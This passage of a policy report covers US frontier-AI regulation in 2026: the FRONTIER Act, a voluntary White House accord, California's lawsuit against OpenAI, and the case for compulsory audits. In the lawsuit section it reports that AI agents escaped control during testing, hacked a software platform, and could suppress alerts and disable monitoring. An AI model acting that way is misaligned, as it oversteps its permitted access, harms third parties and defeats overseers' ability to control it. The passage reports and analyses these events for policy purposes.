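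### The federal bill and the White House accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Obernolte's office says the bill would set requirements, including independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, based on a developer's size. It would also create one national standard for transparency and auditing, to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

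According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would have licensed verifiers check developers and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department had already ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, so the bill would partly codify a power the government had used by other means. By September the House had only referred the bill to committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows.

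A national standard would give developers one set of rules, which would benefit companies that sell the same model everywhere. It could also replace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Illinois has prepared for a milder outcome by setting up a process for accepting compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules, including audit rules, in place of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

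The White House accord requires much less. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September. CBS News described it as a statement of principles that would commit the companies, voluntarily, to "robust internal controls". ITPro reported that OpenAI cited its commitment to independent assessments under the accord when it announced its first four assessors, so the accord may have had some influence. But a company that dropped its auditor next year would face no legal penalty.

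### California's suit against OpenAI

Existing law can also force a developer to answer questions. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Neither claim depends on the breach being a critical safety incident under SB 53.

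Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

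OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the company denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards.

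Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring and more secure test environments. He also seeks civil penalties of \$2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalties would total \$200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could cost the company far more.

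The suit could produce something close to a compulsory audit after the event. Daniel Ho of Stanford, who co-wrote the study of auditors' access, told Myrow that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, might generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The state's lawyers wouldn't be restricted to the seven questions that limited METR's investigation. But a settlement could end the case before the evidence became public, and a judge could seal documents that contain trade secrets.

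Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites the company's October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research on how hard it is to supervise capable models. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, but the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for a lack of transparency, so publishing less would carry legal risk too.

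Florida's attorney general has gone further in one respect by asking a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless the company meets conditions that include third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, it could make outside oversight compulsory for OpenAI without a new statute.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

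Voluntary audits provide the most information about the developers most willing to be audited. A law can require audits of developers that would never volunteer, and give auditors a right to evidence. It also avoids the antitrust problem, because companies following the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

A law can also solve the problem in the two-company example, but only if a company loses more by skipping the audit than it gains. Current American penalties may be too low. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is \$1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately deep audit costs at minimum, so a company that considered only those two figures would have little reason to choose the audit. Later fines of up to \$3 million would change the calculation, as would the publicity. If audits had to finish before release, even \$3 million would be small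 compared with the roughly \$460 million in revenue that the hypothetical company deferred by waiting four weeks. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be \$1.8 billion for that company, which had \$60 billion in revenue.

The main argument against mandatory audits is that nobody has agreed on what a good AI audit is. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's known problems. An official certificate based on weak tests could make the public more confident than the evidence justifies. Illinois partly avoids this problem by having auditors check whether a company followed its own rules, which requires less new science than measuring the risk of losing control of a model. However, a developer with vague rules may pass more easily than one with precise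 rules.

There are also too few auditors, and a compulsory audit could have them checking paperwork instead of testing models. Illinois can probably manage because few developers exceed the revenue threshold. The shortage would become serious if several states each required a separate audit, which is a reason for either a federal standard or an agreement among states to accept each other's audits.

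The burden on smaller companies is easier to reduce. A \$1 million audit would cost a company with \$500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, 120 times the share for a company with \$60 billion. The Illinois threshold exempts companies with revenue below \$500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company might build a very capable model cheaply, for instance by distilling a larger one. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might in future pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

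Industry critics of an earlier federal draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their objection would be strongest against a law that kept every model off the market until an auditor declared it safe, because auditors can't yet judge that reliably. Illinois's much narrower requirement, a yearly check on whether the largest developers keep their published promises, is hard to reject on the same grounds.
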